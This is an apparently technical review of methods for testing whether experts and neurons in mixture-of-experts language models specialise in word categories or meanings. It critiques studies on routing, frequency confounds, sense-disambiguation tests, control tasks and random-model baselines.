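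The three categories come from a theory of human language that separates stored words from rules. Lexical words are mostly irregular forms, such as "became". Grammatical words are regular past tenses and auxiliary verbs that agree with their subject. Syntactic words include subordinating conjunctions, such as "although", and the main words of certain subordinate clauses. GPT-5.1 wrote the test sentences, and a parser checked that each contained a word of the right kind. The final set had 12,000 records, with 2,000 for each category in each language, so differences in base rate can't explain the results.

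For each layer, Gopinath and colleagues averaged the router's probabilities over the words in each category and computed the mutual information between expert and category. It was highest in layer 5, at 0.1148. With natural logarithms, which they use for entropy, the maximum for three equal categories is 1.10, so knowing the expert removes about 10% of the uncertainty about the category. When they shuffled the labels 1,000 times, the mutual information averaged 0.0003 and never reached the value for the real labels.

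The baseline of 0.0003 is too low, because the researchers shuffled by sentence while the test set repeats a small number of words. Their examples include 1,500 records with only 46 different irregular English verb forms, 3,000 with 21 conjunctions and 1,500 with 17 auxiliaries. With another 1,500 for irregular plurals, the total is 7,500, but the test set has only 6,000 English records. The counts may therefore come from a larger pool, though the test set probably repeats words to a similar degree. If the whole test set contained 200 different words, and the router treated every occurrence of a word alike, shuffling by word would raise the baseline to about 0.02, which is still well below the score in layer 5.

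#### Random routers and a second seed

Gopinath and colleagues also trained a version that chose experts at random and one whose router was frozen at its random starting weights while the rest of the model learned. In layer 5, the version with random choice scored 0.0018. The version with the frozen router scored 0.0274, about a quarter of the main result. They conclude that most of the effect requires a trained router but that the remaining quarter is not negligible.

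Neither choosing experts at random nor using a frozen router helps separate category from frequency. A random choice can't depend on either. A frozen router still receives hidden states from a trained model, so if those states differ between common and rare words, it will send the two groups of words to different experts to some extent. The main router could have learned to use the same difference more fully.

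Halving the load-balancing penalty raised the score to 0.1482 and made expert use more uneven. This fits the idea that balancing limits how cleanly a router can divide words, but it doesn't show which property of the words the router uses.

Training again from a different random seed gave a pooled score of 0.089 in layer 5 for the main version, which is reasonably close to the first. In the version with mixed languages, the scores for the separate languages changed completely:

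| Layer 5 | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Main version, English | 0.103 | 0.148 |
| Main version, German | 0.144 | 0.063 |
| Mixed version, English | 0.646 | 0.078 |
| Mixed version, German | 0.112 | 0.213 |

Both seeds used the same categories and word lists, and word frequencies in the training text should have been nearly the same. If category or frequency had a fixed effect, the two seeds would have had similar scores. The English score instead fell eightfold, which suggests that much of the score depends on how a particular router divides up the words. Gopinath and colleagues therefore make no claims about the scores for single languages. They do claim that training in stages makes the two languages more equal, which held for both seeds.

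They also computed the mutual information between routing and category conditional on language. In layer 5 of the main version it was 0.1235, slightly higher than the unconditional score, so the effect doesn't come from the router merely distinguishing English from German.

#### The frequency bands

To control for word frequency, Gopinath and colleagues divided English words into three frequency bands and recomputed the score in each, comparing only irregular words with regular ones. They used lemma frequencies from the model's own training data, which avoids the problem of relying on counts from a different corpus.

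| Frequency band | Main version, layer 5 | Mixed version, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.0149 | 0.0055 |
| Medium | 0.0206 | 0.0976 |
| Rare | 0.2261 | 0.2494 |

They point out that the score is above zero in every band and highest for rare words, and correctly conclude that the most common words alone can't explain the effect. If the router had only separated a few very common irregular verbs from everything else, the rare band would have scored close to zero.

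But the effect in the table could also rest on a few rare words. The maximum score for two equally large groups is 0.69, so in the main version, routing removes only about 2% of the uncertainty about a word's group for frequent words and about 3% for medium-frequency words. Nearly all of the effect is in the rare band, which probably has the fewest irregular words, since *MORFES* notes that the most irregular verbs of a language are also among its most frequent.

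A small number of words can produce a high score by accident. Suppose the rare band contains ten irregular and ten regular words, with equally many sentences for each. If the router assigns each word at random to one of the eight experts and sends every occurrence there, the expected mutual information is about 0.22, almost the same as the observed 0.2261, even though the routing doesn't depend on irregularity. The real router spreads its probability over several experts, which would lower the figure, while an uneven number of sentences per word would raise it. Gopinath and colleagues don't report the number of different words or a shuffled baseline for each band, so we can't tell from the table whether the score reflects irregularity or the small number of words.

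The tokenizer could also explain the result in the rare band. It is more likely to split rare words, and a rare regular verb may end in a separate "ed" token that an irregular verb lacks. Gopinath and colleagues say that most of their test words are single tokens and that different ways of combining the pieces gave stable results, but they didn't repeat this check on the final data. Even a modest number of split words could matter if most were in one band.

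The bands also leave out the comparisons where frequency is most likely to matter. They cover neither German nor the syntactic category, which includes common function words such as "because". The Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) between the categories' average routing was 0.12 for syntactic and lexical words and 0.11 for syntactic and grammatical words, but only 0.08 for lexical and grammatical words. The frequency control therefore covers only the pair of categories that differ least. In the mixed version, the English score of 0.646 is far above anything in the table, so most of it probably comes from words the bands don't cover.

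Gopinath and colleagues tried a stricter control, balancing irregular and regular words for frequency, but left it out of the final analysis. They explain that word frequencies in their training data were too skewed to build well-matched sets with enough different words. The reason is legitimate, but the analysis still lacks the control most relevant to the objection. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't fully separated category from frequency, token identity and part of speech, and they claim only that routing is sensitive to the categories.

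The existing records could provide some of the missing evidence. The researchers could list the words in the rare band, shuffle the labels by word within it, and recompute the score with each word left out in turn. If removing one or two verbs lowered the score from 0.2261 to the level of the other bands, those verbs would account for the effect. To test the syntactic words, the researchers would need new sentences containing both common conjunctions and rarer ones such as "whereas" and "lest", along with lexical and grammatical words that match the conjunctions in frequency.

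## Separating a category from particular words, contexts and positions

An expert that seems to respond to a category, such as time words, may instead respond to a few particular words, the vocabulary of one topic, a position in the sentence or the way the tokenizer splits words. Controlling for frequency does not rule out these explanations, because words with the same frequency can differ in all of these ways.

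Suppose a tester pairs each of 20 time words with another word of the same frequency. The expert receives every occurrence of six of the time words and none of the other 34 words. The share of a word's occurrences that the expert receives is therefore higher for time words by an average of 6/20 = 0.3. When the tester randomly swaps the labels within pairs, only those six pairs can change the score, and it reaches 0.3 only if all six keep their labels, which has a probability of 1/64, or 0.016. The expert passes the test at the 5% level even though it receives none of the occurrences of 14 of the 20 time words. Reporting each word's share next to the average would show this.

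Testing other explanations requires new phrases. Suppose that an expert receives "March" in "They moved to Spain in March" and that every word in the table below is a single token. Each row shows which words the expert would receive if the explanation on the left were true.

| What the expert responds to | in **March** | Jo **March** | in **October** | in **Paris** | the **deadline** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
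| Months | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| The word form "March" | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Any word after "in" | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Capitalised single tokens | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Vocabulary of dates and schedules | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

No two rows of the table are the same, so the five phrases together identify the right explanation if it is in the table. "Jo March" keeps the word "March" but changes its meaning, while "in October" and "in Paris" keep the context but change the word. Researchers use larger versions of both designs.

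Position can also mean distance from the start of the text. A tester can check for its effect by putting an unrelated sentence in front, which moves every word without changing its immediate neighbours. Ye and colleagues found information about position mostly in the part of the hidden state that the router ignores, so position is probably a greater risk in tests of inner neurons than in tests of routing.

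### The same word in different senses

Several time words have other meanings, such as "spring" (a season or a coil) and "date" (a day or a fruit). For each word, the tester measures how often the expert receives it in the time sense and subtracts how often it does in the other sense. Spelling, tokenization and overall frequency cancel out because the word is the same. The tester can compare the average difference with chance by randomly swapping the two senses for each word, as with matched pairs.

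Most language models process text from left to right, so the words that settle a word's meaning have to come before it. "The spring was late" and "The spring was rusty" are identical up to and including "spring", so the router has to treat that word the same way in both. The tester can write sentences that settle the meaning earlier, or repeat the word after the sentence and record where the router sends the repetition.

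A sense test also needs pairs in which the word keeps its sense but the sentence changes, because attention mixes the surrounding words into the hidden state and can change which experts run. Suppose a layer runs eight of its 128 experts per token. If "bank" in a sentence about rivers shares an average of three experts with "bank" in a sentence about finance, five of the eight change. But if "bank" in two different sentences about finance shares an average of only 3.4, then 4.6 experts change even when the sense doesn't, and the change of sense accounts for only 0.4 of an expert. A single contrast, such as the river bank and central bank that Ternovtsii and Bilak compared, can't separate the effect of sense from the effect of the surrounding words.

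Comparing expert selections across contexts requires a separate baseline for each layer. In their study of router geometry, Wang and colleagues compared the experts that gpt-oss-20b selects for "apple" in everyday text and in text about programming. The selections overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. The researchers had expected this because the first layer receives little more than the token's own vector, and each later layer adds information from the context. They dispute an earlier finding, from a model called OpenMoE, that routing does not depend on context, and attribute that finding to insufficient training. But the overlap between the experts selected for "apple" in two everyday sentences would probably also fall with depth, so a fall alone isn't evidence that routing responds to meaning.

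Comparing same-sense pairs with different-sense pairs does not control for topic. Two sentences about finance tend to share words such as "loan" and "deposit", so a router that responded only to topic would still choose more of the same experts for same-sense pairs than for different-sense pairs. The tester can add pairs that change a word's sense within one topic, such as "the bank charged interest" and "the bank expressed interest".

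The same problem affects a comparison by Ye and colleagues. They plotted 500 paths of the colon through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using the top-ranked expert in each layer. Some colons marked a type in Python code, some introduced what followed, and some separated hours from minutes. The three uses followed visibly different paths, while colons with the same use stayed close together, so the token alone does not determine the path. But colons that mark a type occur in code and the others mostly don't, so the router may be distinguishing code from prose rather than one use of the colon from another. Comparing the type marker with the colon after "else" in Python would keep the topic the same.

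### Different words in the same context

A substitution test changes one word and keeps the rest of the sentence. For example, the tester can complete "They will meet on" with "Monday", "Friday", "Zoom" or "stage". The text before the final word is identical, so any difference in routing comes from that word. An expert labeled "days of the week" should receive "Monday" and "Friday" but not the other two. If it receives all four, it probably responds to the context. If it receives only "Monday", the label is too broad.

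Substitutes can differ from the words they replace in frequency, spelling and tokenization, so the tester has to match them on these. They should also fit the sentence about equally well. If "cucumber" replaces "Monday" in "They will meet on Monday", a component that responds to unexpected words would distinguish the two without representing days. The tester can measure fit by the probability the model assigns to each word given the text before it.

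Sense pairs and substitutions rule out different explanations. Sense pairs show whether a response depends on anything besides the word form, but they only work with ambiguous words, which are a small and unusual part of most categories. Substitutions can cover a whole category, but the swapped words always differ in more than meaning.

### A study that used both designs

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) applied both designs to six models in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*. They had presented an earlier version, *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, as a study of one model, DeepSeek R1.

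The sense test used about 1,000 sentence pairs from Word-in-Context, a public dataset in which both sentences in a pair contain the same target word, used in either the same sense or different senses. The same-sense pairs provide the baseline. The model was prompted to define the target word. The substitution test used sentences from SWORDS, a dataset of word substitutes, and replaced the target word with a similar or dissimilar word.

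In both tests, Olson and colleagues measured how much the selected experts overlapped and corrected for chance. The correction makes models comparable, because two random selections of K experts out of E share K²/E experts on average, which is 1 if a layer runs eight of 64 experts and 0.5 if it runs eight of 128.

The paper reports statistically significant evidence that meaning affects routing, but the effects are small. It gives their sizes only in charts, on an axis that runs from 0 to 0.06. If the axis shows a share of the selected experts, an effect of 0.06 is about half an expert out of eight.

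With so many pairs, small effects can easily be statistically significant. Suppose there are 500 pairs of each kind and the overlap has a standard deviation of 0.1 from pair to pair. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.006, so a difference of 0.03 is almost five standard errors from zero. That difference would still be too small for a tester to identify which sense of a word a particular sentence contained. A request for a definition makes the word's meaning unusually relevant, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary text.

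These results are good evidence that routing depends on more than the token, but they aren't evidence that any particular expert has one meaning, because the overlap is measured across all the selected experts. A small average effect could come from a few experts that respond strongly to meaning or from many that respond slightly. To find out which, a tester would have to compute the difference between senses for each expert and correct for the number of experts.

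### A predictor that knows only the word

Tests for grammatical categories need another comparison, because most words have one usual part of speech. "The" is almost always a determiner and "because" a conjunction. If a router sent each word to its own fixed set of experts, a classifier could learn which experts go with which words and use them to predict the part of speech, even though the router didn't respond to grammar.

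*Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, an early study from 2024, compared how well the selected experts and the word itself predict a token's part of speech. It used six models and 5,000 English sentences, or about 116,000 tokens. For each model, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict a token's part of speech from the experts selected in every layer. Accuracy ranged from 75% for OLMoE to 89% for Phi-3.5-MoE. A predictor that always gave a word its most common part of speech was more accurate, at 91%.

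The researchers reply that the comparison is uneven, since the classifier is given only the path and not the word. This is a reasonable answer if the claim is that paths contain information about parts of speech, but it doesn't support the claim that experts specialise in them, because the path may identify the word, and through it the part of speech. The researchers also split the data into training and test sets by token, so common words such as "the" appeared in both, and the classifier could score well by memorising their paths.

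In three models, removing the early layers from the path lowered accuracy more than removing the late ones. This fits the explanation that the classifier recognises words, because hidden states in early layers depend mostly on the token. The result doesn't prove that explanation, since a model could also work out parts of speech early.

The study may also have underestimated how much information the paths contain. Its classifier received the expert numbers as ordinary quantities, as if expert 7 lay between experts 6 and 8, although the numbering is arbitrary. This encoding probably makes learning harder when there are many experts. The three models with 60 or 64 experts per layer had the lowest accuracies, from 75% to 82%.

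Words with more than one part of speech allow a fairer test. For "march", the tester can train a classifier to tell the verb from the noun using only the word's routing, and compare it with a predictor that always chooses the more common use. If the classifier does better on many such words, the routing depends on something in the context. The test is useful only with sentences in which the grammar is clear before the word, for the same reason as with "spring".

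### When the choice of token hides a difference

A confound can also make specialised experts look general. Suppose one expert handles medical terms and another handles legal terms, and a tester compares medical and legal exam questions. If every prompt ends with "Answer:" and the tester records only which experts process the last token, both experts may appear unused, and the two subjects may seem to share all their experts even though the text of the questions used different ones.

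This may explain a result that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Illusion of Specialization* for OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, into nine domains, such as physics, the humanities, and law and business. For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over the questions and listed the experts with the highest averages, taking as many as the model runs per token. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

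The average similarity was 0.87 in all three models. At that level, two domains' lists of eight experts typically share seven or eight, whereas two random lists of eight from 64 experts would share one on average. Wang and colleagues used the term "standing committee" for the experts that ranked high in nearly every domain. The committee usually had one to five experts per layer and received up to 70% of the routing weight. They concluded that specialisation is far less common than researchers believe.

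By default, however, they recorded the routing at the last token of each question. The paper doesn't print the prompts, so it doesn't show whether they all end with the same token. If each prompt ends with the text of the last answer option, the final tokens differ between questions and the high overlap is more impressive. Either way, the model is at the same stage of the same task, about to choose an answer.

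The reported concentration of routing also resembles that of a single kind of token. Wang and colleagues measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all experts have equal weight and approaches 1 if one expert has all the weight. If a router gives equal weight to K of E experts and none to the rest, the coefficient is 1 − K/E.

| Model | Experts per token | One token, equal weights | Reported average |
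|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.938 | 0.947 |

The reported values are close to what a single token would produce. They show that the last tokens of different questions mostly go to the same experts, not that a few experts dominate the processing of whole texts. Such dominance would be surprising in models whose training spreads tokens across experts.

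Switching off the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced the share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 19%, depending on the layer. The share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to at least 33%. Both changes would also occur if the committee mainly helped the model produce an answer in the right format. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the effect with that of switching off other experts that the model uses equally often.

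#### The extension to web text

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on web text to check whether the result depended on multiple-choice questions. They ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 texts in ten languages. The domains were now four groups of languages: European, Asian, Middle Eastern, and a mixed group of English and Russian. In the 14 layers they list, they again found committees of one to four experts, which received 12% to 66% of the routing weight.

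This shows that small committees can occur outside exam questions and across languages. But it doesn't retest the claim about subjects, because the groups differ in language, not subject. Wang and colleagues also don't give a similarity between the groups to compare with 0.87.

The members of the committees also changed with the text. In the same 14 layers, the committees for exam questions had 32 members in total, and only eight of them were also on the committees for web text. Chance would produce about one match, so some experts seem to be widely useful. But the other 24 members were not shared, so the committees are not a fixed core of the model.

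#### How much of the conclusion survives

Other evidence suggests that the shared format made the subjects look more alike. Zhou and colleagues compared the neurons that contributed most to multiple-choice questions with those that contributed most to free-form text on the same subject or in the same language. Two samples in the same format shared 61% to 67% of these neurons, while samples in different formats shared 35%.

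Zhou and colleagues also counted routing over whole texts, and found differences between subjects in two of the same model families. They looked at the experts enriched in neurons for one kind of text. These experts' combined share of the routing was higher in new text of that kind than in other text, by 26 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 13.5 points in OLMoE. The kinds of text included code and Chinese, which differ more than exam subjects do, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

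Routing can still differ between texts that end in the same token. In *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated 64 answers to each of a set of maths problems and compared the routing at the point where the model produced its end-of-text token. For ten random problems, fewer than 5% of the nearest neighbours in routing came from a different problem. However, they recorded the routing while the model was predicting that token, so its input was the previous token, which may have differed between problems. Still, a router can send last tokens to mostly the same experts while the exact weights depend on the content. The procedure of Wang and colleagues relies on such differences, because it forms committees only for domains whose routing vectors are sufficiently distinct from those of other domains.

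These results show only that the models use mostly the same experts for different subjects when they are about to answer an exam question. To find out whether they also do so while reading the question, the tester would have to record expert use at every token. Averaging by word type would stop "the" and "of" from dominating the comparison. The tester would also need to measure the similarity between two random halves of the data for the same subject. A similarity of 0.87 between subjects would mean almost no specialisation if the halves had a similarity of 0.88, but it would mean that subjects do differ if the halves had a similarity of 0.99.

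### Predicting the response to unseen words

Testing on words that weren't used to choose the label helps show whether an expert responds to a category or only to particular words. An expert that responds to only six time words will probably do well on the words that led to its discovery and poorly on other time words.

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts neither specialize in broad domains nor simply process particular tokens. Their test uses new sentences that a language model wrote from the experts' labels, but these may contain the same typical words as the passages the labels were based on. Excluding those words would make the test stronger evidence that the experts don't just respond to particular tokens.

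The unseen words should also differ in form from the ones used to find the label. If the first set contains "Monday" and "Tuesday", an expert may respond to "Friday" only because it ends in "-day". Useful checks include "birthday" and "holiday", which have that ending but are not days of the week, and "weekend" and "fortnight", which lack it. Translations such as "lundi" and "Montag" are a harder test. Ye and colleagues report that whole paths through the layers group tokens by function across languages, even though single experts mix unrelated concepts. An expert that doesn't respond to "lundi" may still be an expert for English weekdays, in which case the label should include the language.

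As with concepts outside the category, the sample size limits how much a successful test can prove. If the expert responds to all n words in a random sample from the category, the tester can be 95% confident that it responds to at least 0.05^(1/n) of the category, which is 74% for ten words. To show that it responds to at least 95% of the category, the tester needs 59 unseen words without a failure. For small categories such as weekdays, the tester has to list the untested words individually.

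When the expert fails on some of the unseen words, the words it misses may suggest a better label. An expert that receives "decade" and "century" but not "noon" or "midnight" may respond to lengths of time rather than to time in general. The tester then needs more unseen words, such as "millennium" and "dusk", to test the new label.

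## Comparing with arbitrary labels and untrained models

A component can score above chance even if the model never learned the category. A classifier trained on the component's responses may have memorised which words belong to the category. Some patterns in text are also so regular that a network with random weights will reproduce them. To find out how much these effects add to the score, the tester can repeat the whole procedure with meaningless labels, or on a model that lacks the training in question.

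### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probing classifier finds parts of speech in a model's activations or learns them from its own training examples. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and about 40,000 English sentences in which each word has one of 45 part-of-speech labels. For comparison, they built a control task:

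1. For each word type, draw one of the 45 labels at random, in the same proportions as in the real data.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that label, whatever its context.
3. Train the same kind of classifier on these labels and measure its accuracy on other sentences.

"Dog" might become a preposition and "cat" an adverb. No grammatical knowledge helps to predict such labels, so the classifier has to memorise each word's label separately. They then define

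selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Classifier | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four do almost equally well on the real task, but the second could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points and almost quadrupled its selectivity.

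Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear classifier had higher selectivity on ELMo's second layer than on its first (31.4 against 26.0), although its accuracy was slightly lower (96.6% against 97.2%), which alone would suggest that the first layer represents parts of speech better. On an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, accuracy was 96.3%, almost as high as on the second layer, but selectivity was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is harder to read from the second layer, so classifiers there have to rely more on grammatical information.

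### Objections to selectivity

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that selectivity penalises classifiers for memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also point out that the control task gives each word a single label, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. A lookup table is therefore the ideal solution to a control task but would be a poor one for a task that depends on context.

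They prefer to keep the real labels and change the input to the classifier. If T is the label, R the activation and c(R) a vector that depends only on the word, the information gained from context is

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

This generalizes the comparison between a classifier and a predictor given only the word. For multilingual BERT, the estimated gain for parts of speech was positive in only five of 11 languages, and at most 9% of the uncertainty about the label. For grammatical relations, which depend more on context, it was positive in all 11 languages, but at most about 12%. The true gain can't be negative, so the negative estimates show how much the result depends on training the classifiers well.

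*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on a control task comes only from the classifier. Its method, which prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74% on random part-of-speech labels, although other tests in the paper suggested that the method itself learned little. Activations that preserve each word's identity make any labels assigned by word easier to learn, so accuracy on a control task depends on the activations too. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to describe the labels given the activations. Memorised labels take extra bits, so the tester doesn't have to tune the classifier for selectivity.

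These objections mostly concern how to choose a classifier. For a claim about one neuron or expert, the narrower question is whether the same procedure would have found an equally good component for a meaningless category. The tester can check this directly by running the procedure with random labels.

### An arbitrary category for one neuron or expert

A classifier that applies a threshold to one neuron can't memorise much, but searching for the best neuron can have the same effect as memorising. Suppose a tester has 20 time words and 20 other words, and searches 10,000 neurons that have nothing to do with time. Each neuron responds to a random half of the words, and its response to a given word is always the same. A typical neuron will classify 20 of the 40 words correctly, but the best one will get about 32 right, or 80%.

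Testing on new sentences with the same words won't lower this score. If the best neuron for the real labels gets 36 words right, or 90%, it is only ten points better than the best neuron for an arbitrary category. But on new words, the best neuron for the arbitrary category falls to 50%, because its responses to them are unrelated to their random labels. A control task is therefore most useful when there are no unseen words left to test, as with the days of the week.

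To compare an expert's routing with arbitrary labels, the tester replaces each word in the category with a random word of similar frequency, then searches all experts for the one that best fits the new set. Repeating this for 100 arbitrary sets gives a typical score for a meaningless category. A permutation test by word type relabels words in the same way, but here the tester reports the size of the scores as well as how often they exceed the real category's score.

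To test neurons inside an expert, the tester keeps only the tokens that reach the expert and assigns random labels to them, giving every occurrence of a word the same label. Suppose a concept in program code has five spellings and its best neuron has an F1 of 0.95. If the best neurons for random sets of five words average 0.90, the 0.95 mostly reflects how easily some neuron can pick out five words.

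#### Building the confound into the labels

A neuron that responds only to frequency can have high selectivity, because random labels, like shuffled ones, don't control for frequency. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it interprets high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property itself.

The solution is to design the control around the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position in this way. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only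 from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

The probes scored higher than the second control by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1. Position therefore can't explain all of their success. Shuffling the labels within frequency bands controls for frequency in the same way.

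### Good neurons or a good classifier

When a classifier uses only the highest-ranked neurons, as in k-sparse probing, high accuracy could mean that the ranking found the right neurons, or that the classifier does well with almost any neurons. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) separated these two explanations by combining each ranking with different classifiers. The study treated the 768 numbers in multilingual BERT's hidden states as neurons and tested 156 combinations of language, layer and grammatical attribute, such as tense or gender.

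One study compared three neuron rankings with their reversed versions and with a random order. In almost half of the combinations, all the rankings beat the random order, which beat all the reversed ones. In the rest, one classifier did better with random or bottom-ranked neurons than the other did with its own top-ranked neurons. The classifier that often won in this way models each neuron's values as a bell curve. It also had lower selectivity, so it was probably memorising words.

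A tester can apply the same check to a single neuron by keeping the classifier fixed and replacing the neuron with random ones from the same layer or expert. This would expose the problem with experts that receive mostly positive tokens, because any neuron in them would give a high F1.

Antverg and Belinkov also found that the best neurons for a classifier were not always the ones the model used. Ranking neurons by the difference between their average values for each label usually gave lower classifier accuracy than the other two methods. But for English tense in layer 2, shifting the values of this method's top 30 neurons changed 38% of the model's predictions to another form of the same verb. Shifting the top 150 neurons in the bell-curve classifier's ranking changed only 26%.

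### What each baseline model removes

Arbitrary labels test the procedure, but they can't show why an expert responds selectively to a real category. Days of the week, for example, resemble each other in ways that random words don't. To find out whether the router learned to use that resemblance or would have grouped the days together anyway, the tester has to compare it with another model.

| Baseline | What it removes | What can still produce a preference |
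|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Everything the model learned | Word identity, shared word pieces, position |
| Random layers, trained token vectors | Learned use of context | Similarities between token vectors, including frequency |
| Frozen random router | Learned router weights | Learned hidden states |
| Random choice of experts for each token | Any link between token and expert | Sampling error, flaws in the score |
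| Dense model | The division into experts | Everything else that training teaches |

A model with random weights still gives every token its own fixed vector, so its router will send most occurrences of "Sunday" to the same experts if the context changes the hidden state only slightly. Consistent routing of one word, which OLMoE showed for "Sunday", is therefore not evidence of learning. Routing several related words to the same expert is better evidence. If an untrained router spreads words evenly over 64 experts, the probability that "Tuesday" and "Thursday" both have the same first-choice expert as "Sunday" is 1/64², or 1 in 4,096.

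If the router is random but the token vectors are trained, the router may well send weekdays to the same expert, because their vectors are similar. The grouping then depends on the trained vectors, not on anything the router learned.

A router frozen during training still receives learned hidden states, and the earlier layers can adapt to it. A tester can avoid this adaptation, and avoid training another model, by recording the finished model's hidden states and multiplying them by a random matrix in place of the router. Hidden states often have a large component in common, so the random matrix may send most tokens to a few experts. Adding a constant to each expert's score can spread the tokens more evenly.

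Choosing experts at random for every token should reduce the preference to zero, so any remaining score comes from a fault in the test, such as the upward bias of mutual information. A variant gives each word type a fixed set of random experts, so routing is consistent for each word but unrelated to its meaning. This is much like giving each word a random label. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent ways of controlling a probe.

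Comparing with a dense model of equal size shows whether a result depends on experts, but "equal size" can mean several things. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) studies a related design, in which only the most strongly activated neurons stay on. A language model described 100 random neurons and used the descriptions to predict which passages activate them. Guessing would be right half the time. A dense model with the same error at predicting text scored 0.605, and one with the same number of neurons per layer scored 0.667. The sparse model scored about 0.87, which is 43% higher than the first dense model but only 30% higher than the second. Part of its advantage over the first may therefore come from having more neurons.

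#### When the baseline keeps part of the effect

Suppose time words make up 2% of all tokens, 20% of the tokens sent to the best expert in the trained model, and 8% of those sent to the best expert with a frozen router. The share is 18 percentage points above the base rate in the trained model and 6 points above it with the frozen router, so a third of the effect remains. In Gopinath and colleagues' model, about a quarter remained.

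The tester can attribute only the increase from 8% to 20% to the router's training. The trained router may rely on different information from the frozen router, so the tester can't conclude that a third of the trained router's preference has the same cause as the frozen router's. The tester also has to search for the best expert separately in each model, because expert 5 in one has no connection with expert 5 in the other.

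If an untrained model shows the full effect, the effect can't be credited to training, but the claim of monosemanticity could still be true. A neuron with random weights could respond to only one word, and it would be monosemantic for that word.

### Random models with readable features

Automated descriptions make it easy to mistake an untrained component for a learned one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using features from sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token vectors, and others had random ones. As a further control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if the same token had appeared before.

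A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then judged whether marked tokens in new examples fitted the descriptions. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained model. The control with inconsistent token vectors scored close to chance, so the random copies did well largely because they preserve the identity of each token.

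Many features in the randomised models responded to a single token. One feature in a randomised copy of the largest model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". In the automated description, it was a feature for people or entities with authority over something.

To detect such features, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

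H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

where p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has H = 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has H = 3. In trained models, H rose in later layers, while in random copies it stayed low. High values alone don't indicate meaning, since the control with inconsistent vectors had them too. But only the trained models had features that were both spread over many tokens and easy to describe. A tester can compute H for a neuron in the same way, and a low value is a warning that the label may describe a word instead of a category.

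Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones. They object only to using average scores as proof. The gap between trained and random models was wider for small models, which fits an earlier study in which the scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought that the automated scoring explained part of them. This view largely agrees with the paper, which is about the scoring.

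#### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the decoder gives each feature a direction used to rebuild the activations. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on activations from Gemma-2-2B. In some versions they fixed the encoder or decoder directions at random values, and in a "soft-frozen" version they let the decoder directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

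The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores aren't enough to establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. But the soft-frozen version is far from random, because its encoder trains freely and each decoder direction only has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Training can therefore give a decoder direction a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

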